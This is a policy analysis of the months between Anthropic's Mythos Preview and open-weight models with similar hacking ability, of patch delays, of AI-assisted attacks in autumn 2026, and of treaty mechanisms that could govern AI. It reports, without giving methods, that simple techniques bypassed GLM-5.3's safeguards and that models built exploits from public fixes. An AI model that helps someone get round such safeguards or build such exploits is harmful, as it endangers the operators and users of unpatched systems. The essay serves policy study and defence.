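In the United States, the main additions were voluntary. In early August the White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, two months after President Trump's executive order on sharing models before release and weeks after AI agents had breached companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House kept the framework secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not judge what result would lead officials to object to a release. On October 9, Trump's new AI task force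 went further and said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, though Congress had passed no law requiring this. California had required large developers to report serious safety incidents since January.

On October 12, Britain announced plans that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Five weeks later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British controls on AI, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous development or deployment. The committee also called for stronger safeguards before irreversible releases, which would cover open-weight models. It can only make recommendations,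 and governments normally have two months to reply, so AISI was likely to enter 2027 still relying on developers' consent.

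## The time defenders had after the 2026 cyber models

An early warning about a model's hacking ability is useful only if defenders act before the ability spreads. In 2026, they had just under five months to do so. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and let selected defenders use it first. In late August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could do much the same. No government was enforcing a rule against the spread of that ability, so the result depended mostly on how defenders used the time.

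### The case for adaptation

Toner calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when experts can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that ability is widely available. Since cheaper training will eventually spread any fixed capability, Toner wants society to use the interval to build defences. Writing as a non-expert, Toner sketches what this could mean for hacking: helping operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack.

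Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a more general version of the argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability, taking its spread as given, and they classify measures by the stage at which each interrupts an attack. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For an attack on a power grid, remedies include spare equipment and a rapid repair plan.

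The two ways to lengthen the buffer are to forecast the capability earlier and to delay its spread. Toner therefore supports some restrictions, including developers' habit of keeping their newest models private, and objects only to blocking access indefinitely.

The argument holds only if the forecast is specific enough for people to act on and they can finish the defences in time. Very fast progress could prevent both. If several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could be too much if the buffer is too short, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because society has much less experience of adapting to that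 kind of danger.

### Nonproliferation and resilience

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that powerful states can deter each other but cannot rely on deterring terrorists, so states should limit what terrorists can obtain.

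They think a technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. The second group, in their view, includes AI that can help someone make a bioweapon or attack critical infrastructure. A defender has to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs to find only one that was overlooked.

They propose three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, developers would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and AI companies would block malicious users. They think stopping a rival superpower is implausible, so the controls don't aim to do that. They expect the United States and China to share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear material. Publishing the weights of a model that could help build a weapon of mass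 destruction may be worse than losing them to a rival state, because nobody can take back published weights.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against nonproliferation in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider it brittle because it depends on a single point of control, which one cheaper training method could defeat. With open models only months behind, enforcing it would require increasingly broad powers over what companies and researchers may publish. They would rather spend money on resilience, including AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses.

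Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is automated bug-finding software, which has for years found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download it, but it became mainly a defensive tool, partly because software makers have better access to their own systems than attackers do. They admit that earlier transitions were rough, with teenagers taking major websites offline, and that restricting access to advanced AI may help in the short run. In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Lawfare reached a similar position on hacking, describing the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle".

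But resilience has its own policy latency, because legislators have to fund it, agencies have to coordinate, and thousands of organisations have to do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the US government as bad at this, and think that is why restricting a few companies looks so tempting.

All of these writers could accept a developer holding back a dangerous model for a few months. They disagree about the longer term, where much depends on how slowly defenders move. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that critical infrastructure can run unpatched software for years or even decades, because the system has to operate without interruption or the software's maker has gone out of business. If so, a five-month buffer would do little for a water company. A restriction would have to last for years to protect that company, but in 2026 the capability spread through a Chinese developer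 that the US government did not control.

### From Mythos Preview to open weights

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It withheld the model from commercial release and set up Project Glasswing to give access for defensive work, according to Chmura (2026) in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* reports that the project had roughly 50 partners by May 22. The partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

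The clearest results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla attributes this to better models and to improvements in its own techniques for steering them and filtering out false reports. A small utility company with access to the same model but without staff to develop such techniques would probably have gained much less.

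Governments also gave warnings fairly early. In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), which told organisations to get ready for a flood of updates. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said of the coming change, "The timeline is not years, it is months".

More capable closed models arrived the same month. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the Commerce Department's order soon took both offline for a time. OpenAI made its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less restrictive. It outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

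Open-weight developers followed over the next five months.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Months after Mythos Preview | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | About 2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February |
| Kimi K3 | July 27 | Almost 4 | Better than GLM-5.2, well short of the leaders |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August | Almost 5 | Close to Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4 | About 7 | 81% on a test where its predecessor scored 33% |

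In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from a finding that closed models are safer, but the US testing body CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Epoch AI's cyber index gives a somewhat longer lag of six to seven months.

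Z.ai also gave defenders a small buffer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August but withheld the weights for two weeks. The company also opened a site listing more than 2,400 security flaws that its models had found. Two weeks may be enough for a cloud company to install an urgent fix, but it is very little time for a hospital to do the same.

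Moonshot tried to weaken the model itself by removing cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33% about three months earlier, so the filtering removed 9.5 points from what would have been a 57.5-point gain. That is about a sixth of the gain, or roughly two weeks of progress at that pace.

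This estimate is crude because the last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain. The filtered model also remained good at hacking, probably because much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on hacking material. Still, filtering is one of the few safeguards a developer can apply before publication without relying on the model to refuse requests.

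### The delay in delivering fixes

Finding a flaw protects users only after the software's maker writes a fix and ships it in an update, and users install it. For open-source software, the fix often appears in public code before the update ships, and an attacker who reads it can learn what is wrong with the version people are still running. Security specialists call the time between the public fix and the update the patch gap.

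AI has made the patch gap more dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in which Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. Axios reported this in June, when only people with access to a restricted model could have done it.

By October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also build working exploits from public security fixes. In Epoch AI experiments, it compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, at roughly $1,000 each (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

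The result has limits. Epoch's researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation that a first-time attacker would also need. The attacks on the latest versions relied partly on another flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after Epoch reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about as much and failed. But later attackers can reuse one another's preparation, and Ament and colleagues expect more capable open models to do better.

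Patch delivery adds its own delay, which software makers can shorten without waiting for a government. If a fix is public for seven days before it ships and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, users are exposed for at least five days, plus the time they take to install the update. Shipping the fix after two days would eliminate those five days of exposure. Epoch's researchers think even the weekly updates of Firefox and Chrome may be too slow, and suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

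Browsers largely update themselves, but most organisations' systems do not. Security teams often have to test an update first, in case it crashes something, and installing it can require downtime. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. About 8% were still unfixed after a year. Because these figures cover urgent flaws across all kinds of organisations, fixes probably take longer for less urgent flaws and for flaws in power or water systems.

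Fifty-five days is well within a five-month lag, but those days start only after a flaw has been found and fixed. If a software maker needs a month to write and ship a fix, and customers need about two months to install half of them, defenders have to find the flaw at least three months before attackers get the same ability. With a five-month lag from the April announcement, the deadline was about the end of May. The 10,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners had found by May 22 were just early enough for the quicker half of customers, but that total includes flaws that software makers still had to fix.

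Attackers move much faster. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, in under 10 hours.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 3, the NCSC warned that Britain could face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. By then, officials had seen software makers find and repair flaws much faster, with more than a thousand fixes to the Linux kernel in one month, but they had not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

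Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may be compatible. The attackers the NCSC described in late November mostly used familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, so attacks could have increased without much use of newly discovered software flaws.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). That is a rate of about 1,600 a month, up from fewer than 200 in spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On December 5, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

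The British report is the most specific about open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as attributing the change to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A framework is software that directs a model through an attack, and the resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models. The NCSC did not estimate how many attacks used open models and how many used resellers, and some attacks might have happened even if nobody had published any weights.

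The timing fits GLM-5.3, whose weights appeared just before September, but it also fits the spread of the frameworks. The FBI said both criminals and state-backed groups were using one of these frameworks, Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. By mid-August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, researchers had found open-source AI agents in an attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so that case is not clear evidence about open weights either.

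On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, and he considered this a point against banning open models. Blanco makes the same observation. But victims often discover a breach late and may never learn which model the attacker used, so a month without a public case is only weak evidence of safety.

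The NCSC also said that the new tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. If that is right, many attackers did not need a model as good as Mythos Preview, and the buffer against them may have ended before August. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards, although this does not show that they had used the model in attacks.

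### How far defenders used the buffer

Large software makers used the time well. Mozilla fixed more than a year's worth of bugs in one month, and by November other major companies were issuing hundreds of fixes in a single update. These fixes may have prevented an unknown number of attacks.

Most of the organisations that suffered in the autumn had poor security practices. According to the NCSC, good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A safer browser engine does not protect a council from an attacker who has its password, and Project Glasswing was not set up to find exposed passwords. The best-documented work of 2026 was what Bernardi and colleagues call defence, in this case of widely used software. There is much less evidence of work on what they call remedies, such as backup systems and recovery plans, which would also help against attacks that exploit old mistakes.

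Each better model also finds more flaws for defenders to fix. Mozilla had spent months hardening Firefox with Anthropic's model, but in November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

The episode therefore partly supports Toner's argument. Restricted access gave defenders a head start, and the best-prepared used it well. But it was too short for organisations that needed new staff, budgets or equipment, the group Kapoor and Narayanan worry about most. Hendrycks and colleagues were right about slow patching, but the speed of the Chinese releases is evidence against their hope of controlling access for long. A fair test of their proposal would need Chinese cooperation, which nobody had secured.

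### What would have enlarged it

If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3's weights, defenders would have had about ten more weeks, until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared. A longer delay would have required several competing companies to hold back their models, or their government to make them do so.

Installing fixes faster could have gained nearly as much. If organisations had fixed half of their critical flaws in 14 days instead of 55, defenders could have found flaws about six weeks later and still protected the same share of systems. This needs no agreement with China and also helps against attackers who don't use AI. But hurried updates are more likely to break an organisation's systems, so critical systems need spare capacity and a way to undo a bad update, which would be expensive.

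Defenders could also have started earlier. In February, AISI had shortened its estimate of how long models' hacking ability took to double. If governments had treated that as a forecast and begun paying for basic security work then, the buffer would have been about two months longer. But a trend is less persuasive than a demonstration, and officials who acted on it would have risked spending money on the wrong defences.

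Another buffer may already have started. On December 1, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. If an open-weight model again follows five months later, organisations have until about the end of April 2027 to make these changes.

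## Treaties with built-in ways to change and respond

Governments could not have negotiated a treaty in the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Treaties usually take years to draft, and each country must then formally agree to be bound by the text, often after a vote in its parliament. But negotiators can agree at the start on a quicker way to make later changes, or on a response to a breach. Governments have agreed on such procedures for ozone, chemical weapons and Iran's nuclear programme, and have used all three.

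### The Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and consumption of chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties can change the limits on a chemical it already covers through an adjustment. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

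The Protocol's secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the adjustment passes with two-thirds of the votes, as long as these include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, unless they choose another period. A country that cannot accept the change has to leave the whole Protocol.

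The original voting rule favoured large consumers because the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The London Amendment of 1990, reproduced by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this requirement with the two majorities.

The parties used both routes at the same London meeting, so the delays are easy to compare. They agreed on a set of adjustments on June 29, 1990, which took effect eight months later, on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment first needed 20 ratifications and took effect after 25 months, on August 10, 1992.

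Adjustments greatly tightened the limits on CFCs. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s. In London the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they moved the deadline up to January 1996. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect on September 22, 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

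The Kigali Amendment is a more recent example of the slower route. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they do warm the climate. UNEP's *Kigali Story* dates the amendment's adoption to October 15, 2016, and its entry into force to January 1, 2019. Enough countries had ratified it by November 2017, but the amendment set 2019 as the earliest start, so ratification was not the only cause of the delay.

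The need to ratify matters more for countries that ratify late. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Madagascar became the 174th party to ratify, almost ten years after the Kigali meeting. The Protocol has 198 parties, so about two dozen still had no obligations on HFCs, whereas an adjustment would have bound every party on the same day.

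#### The expert panels

The parties have to base adjustments on expert assessments, which Article 6 of the Protocol requires at least every four years. One panel studies the ozone layer and another studies the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines whether industry can do without a chemical, and at what cost. Many of its members have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals. This gives the panel practical knowledge that governments lack, but also creates conflicts of interest.

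The technology panel's work lets the parties tighten a limit once they know substitutes exist. They did this with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were a less harmful stopgap for CFCs. In 2007 the panel reported on ways to reduce the remaining damage to the ozone layer, focusing on HCFCs. That September, the parties brought the HCFC phase-out forward by about a decade, as set out in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal at the Nineteenth Meeting* (2007).

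Exemptions reduce the harm from a badly set limit. The parties can permit continued production for uses they agree are essential, as they did for asthma inhalers that needed CFCs. If a phase-out is too fast for one product, they can exempt that product without reopening the rest of the schedule.

### Novichok and the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals in three schedules. Countries must declare the listed chemicals and accept inspections of the sites that handle them. The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, which covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons.

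The parties can change the schedules without ratification through Article XV's procedure for technical changes. After a country makes a proposal, the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 90 days to recommend for or against it. The parties then have 90 days to object. If the Council favours the change and nobody objects, the change is approved automatically and takes effect 180 days after the OPCW's head notifies the parties. If any party objects, the decision passes to the next conference of all parties, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote.

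An objection therefore only delays a change, whereas it would stop one of the EU's delegated acts.

On March 4, 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. They used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed during the Cold War. The schedules did not include Novichoks. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

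The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding them in October 2018, and the Executive Council recommended the change on January 14, 2019. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds novichok to banned list* reports that Russia objected at first but relented after making its own proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on November 27. According to the OPCW (2019), its director-general notified the parties on December 10, and the changes took effect 180 days later, on June 7, 2020.

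The listing took effect 27 months after the attack. Seven months passed before anyone made a proposal, and the Council's review took three more. If no party had objected by mid-April 2019, the listing could have taken effect that October, so the objection delayed it by about eight months.

The extra months may also have been worthwhile, since they produced an agreement that Russia accepted and a longer list that included carbamates, another class of nerve agents. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* describes the update as the first change ever made to the treaty, and a difficult one to negotiate. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the decision an important sign of cooperation at a time when the parties were openly accusing each other.

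Policy latency was much longer if counted from the first public sign of the agents. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, revealed its existence in 1992, 28 years before the listing took effect. The procedure can advance a proposal but cannot make a government submit one. Officials also had a reason to keep quiet, since publishing the chemical structures might have helped someone make the agents.

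The Convention bans any toxic chemical made or used as a weapon, whether or not it is listed, so the Salisbury attack was already illegal. The parties needed the later listing mainly for declarations and inspections.

### The Iran snapback

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN lifted its sanctions. The American and European governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new Security Council resolution. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them.

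Any participant in the Iran nuclear deal could complain to the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance" (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. Once a complaint was made, any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, and none could use its veto to stop their return.

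France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on August 28, 2025, citing Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors. On September 19, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which failed on September 26 with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned the next evening, as JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports.

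Russia and China argued that the three European countries had no right to complain because they had broken the deal themselves by imposing their own sanctions on Iran, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. Russia added that the Europeans had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The British ambassador replied that the resolution required only a notice from a participant that believed there had been a serious breach. A statement published by Iran Watch calls the European request "null and void" and denies that it created obligations for other countries.

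The British reading fits the resolution's wording better, since the resolution does not require the Council to find a breach. But the objection about standing had a precedent. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use the snapback two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Council, including France and the United Kingdom, held that the United States was no longer a participant. The negotiators had carefully specified the deadline and the vote, but people could still argue about who was entitled to start the process.

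The dispute matters because the UN relies on its members to enforce sanctions. If Russia and China regard the sanctions as void, they have little reason to inspect cargo or freeze assets. The snapback could not make them carry out the legal decision, even though it prevented them from blocking it.

The snapback was also slower in practice than its 30-day timetable implies. Iran first exceeded the deal's enrichment limits in July 2019, after the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions. The Europeans waited six more years to complain, hoping for a diplomatic solution. By then, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the power to complain was due to expire in less than two months, on October 18, 2025.

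A mistaken snapback would be hard to reverse. One participant's belief was enough to start it, which kept others from obstructing the response, but lifting the sanctions again takes a new resolution with nine votes and no veto. An expiry date on the restored sanctions would have reduced this problem, although Iran might then have waited for them to end.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

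The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first international AI treaty for signature on September 5, 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires its parties to make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect three to four months after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it.

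By July 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including all the G7 countries, according to the Council of Europe. Only the European Union had ratified it, on May 15. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, three of the four ratifications still needed had to come from member states. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* ("Council of Europe framework convention on artificial intelligence and human rights"), an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, showed no other ratifications by the start of September. Even if four countries had ratified that month, the convention could not have taken effect before January 2027, almost 28 months after it opened for signature.

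Changing the convention would be harder than changing the Montreal Protocol. The Council's Committee of Ministers has to approve an amendment, and then every party has to accept it, so a single party could block a change by doing nothing. The parties will also hold conferences, which can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the text but cannot make binding changes.

The one exception is that each party can at any time change its declaration on how it will deal with private companies. It can choose to apply the convention's principles to them or to take "other appropriate measures". The EU chose to apply the principles through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. By changing its declaration, a party can update its own approach quickly, but it cannot require anything new of the others.

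This rigidity does less harm than it would in a treaty full of numerical limits, because the convention has no compute threshold or list of dangerous capabilities to become outdated. Its duty to protect privacy, for example, will apply to future models as well as today's. But the convention stays current partly by leaving out the fastest-moving risks. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use. An internal model like those that found weaknesses in encryption in 2026 would probably not be covered.

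### How the mechanisms would work for AI

| Change | Starting point | Takes effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | Agreed June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 |
| London Amendment | Agreed June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 |
| Kigali Amendment | Agreed October 2016 | January 2019 | 26 |
| Novichok listing | Approved November 2019 | June 2020 | 6 |
| Iran snapback | Complaint in August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 |
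| AI convention | Opened September 2024 | January 2027 at the earliest | At least 27 |

Only the snapback was clearly faster than the half-year or so in which AI capabilities have recently spread. The dates for the adjustments also leave out preparation time. A proposal has to circulate for six months before the meeting, and the UN may take a while to send the notice that starts the final six-month wait. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows that the notice for the adjustments agreed in December 1995 went out two months later. On that timetable, an adjustment takes at least 14 months from proposal to effect, or longer if the proposal just misses an annual meeting.

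If training methods improve sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about eight in 14 months. An AI treaty that limited training compute would therefore need shorter periods. Negotiators could also copy the Montreal Protocol's schedule, which lowered CFC limits on set dates without requiring a new agreement. A compute limit could likewise fall every six months, and the parties would need to vote only when progress was faster or slower than expected.

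The chemicals covered by the ozone treaty were easier to control than frontier AI, and faster procedures would not solve that deeper problem. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, they reported new emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

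Algorithms and model weights have neither advantage, because any of thousands of researchers may discover a better training method, and copying a file releases nothing into the atmosphere that can be measured. A treaty body could vote to ban an open-weight model within a day and still have no way to find the copies.

Advanced chips are more like CFCs because few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them and estimate how much computation they do. A treaty on chips and large data centers could therefore use adjustments much as the Protocol does. Like other controls on computing power, it would work better for a frontier target than for a fixed-capability one.

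The ozone treaty worked partly because companies could sell something less harmful in place of CFCs. A Huawei chip is no less dangerous than the Nvidia chip it replaces, so that kind of substitute only weakens the control. A useful substitute would be a model that does ordinary work but lacks the dangerous ability. Such models exist for some purposes, but Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking even after Moonshot's filtering. A government that wants the strongest military AI may find no substitute acceptable.

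The chemical weapons treaty avoids some of these difficulties by combining a general ban with a list that parties can update. An AI treaty could ban the release of any model that gives substantial help with mass-casualty weapons and keep a separate list of tests that count as evidence. A developer could not then escape the ban because the list was out of date. But it is much less clear whether a model's help is substantial than whether someone has made a nerve agent, and governments would probably argue about what counts as substantial, as they argued over Iran.

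A snapback would suit a bargain in which one side lifts an existing restriction. For example, the United States could ease its chip export rules in return for limits on Chinese training runs, with the old rules returning 30 days after a complaint. Nobody would need to draft new rules in a crisis. But chips delivered in the meantime would stay in China, so the snapback would stop further gains without reversing earlier ones. Whether 30 days is short enough depends on how much progress a cheating party could make in that time, which is also the central problem for a US–China pause.

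#### What AI treaty proposals borrow

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international body certify countries that meet common safety standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries specialised chips. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with countries that have not joined. This gave reluctant governments a reason to join, and denying chips could have the same effect for as long as certified countries made the best ones.

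Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that a network of AI safety institutes closely oversee training above a compute threshold, with the power to pause development if they judge the risk unacceptable. This standing delegation goes well beyond the powers of the ozone panels, which advise governments and cannot order a factory to stop production. The British and American institutes still depend on developers' consent and would need very different mandates to do this.

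Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have proposed a different way to deal with ageing thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), their draft agreement, would limit the scale of training and also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If the ban held, methods would improve more slowly, so the parties would need to update the limits less often. But governments would have to monitor researchers as well as chips, and research is much harder to detect.

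Any treaty body with the power to change limits would also depend on national courts and legislatures. In 2006, in *NRDC v. EPA*, an American appeals court refused to enforce decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. It held that treating such decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional problems, because doing so would delegate lawmaking to an international body. The case concerned exemptions, not adjustments, so it does not settle how a court would treat a new compute limit. Congress could reduce the risk of a court refusing to enforce such a limit by authorizing an American agency to adopt each one as a domestic rule, but the agency's procedure would add to the delay.

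## A US–China pause and the time left to respond

A 30-day response to a broken treaty is quick enough only if the country that broke it needs more than 30 days to gain a decisive advantage. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this time for a country that secretly breaks a pause on frontier AI. Gan calls the time the other country has to act the "response window". In the paper's main example, the window is 12 months when the pause begins and less than six months two years later, even though neither country has developed a better model in the meantime.

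### The terms of Plan A

Gan's test case is Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They stop advancing AI in 2035, at about the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

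The plan assumes that both governments will cheat if they can. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes three steps:

1. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, with inspectors at the few companies that design and make them.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centers large enough to use a power plant's output. The planners expect to find 98.5% of the chips.
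3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can check what the other's chips are doing.

Developers would also have to publish their AI research, though customers' conversations would stay private. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

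### How the follower catches up

In Gan's model, the country that is behind (the follower) advances through its own research and through knowledge it picks up from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. On the model's capability scale, 0 means AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and 1 means it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower at about −0.0585, which puts it six months behind.

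Suppose the leader stops. Each month, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, a, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap was G when the leader stopped, then after t months it is

(G + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

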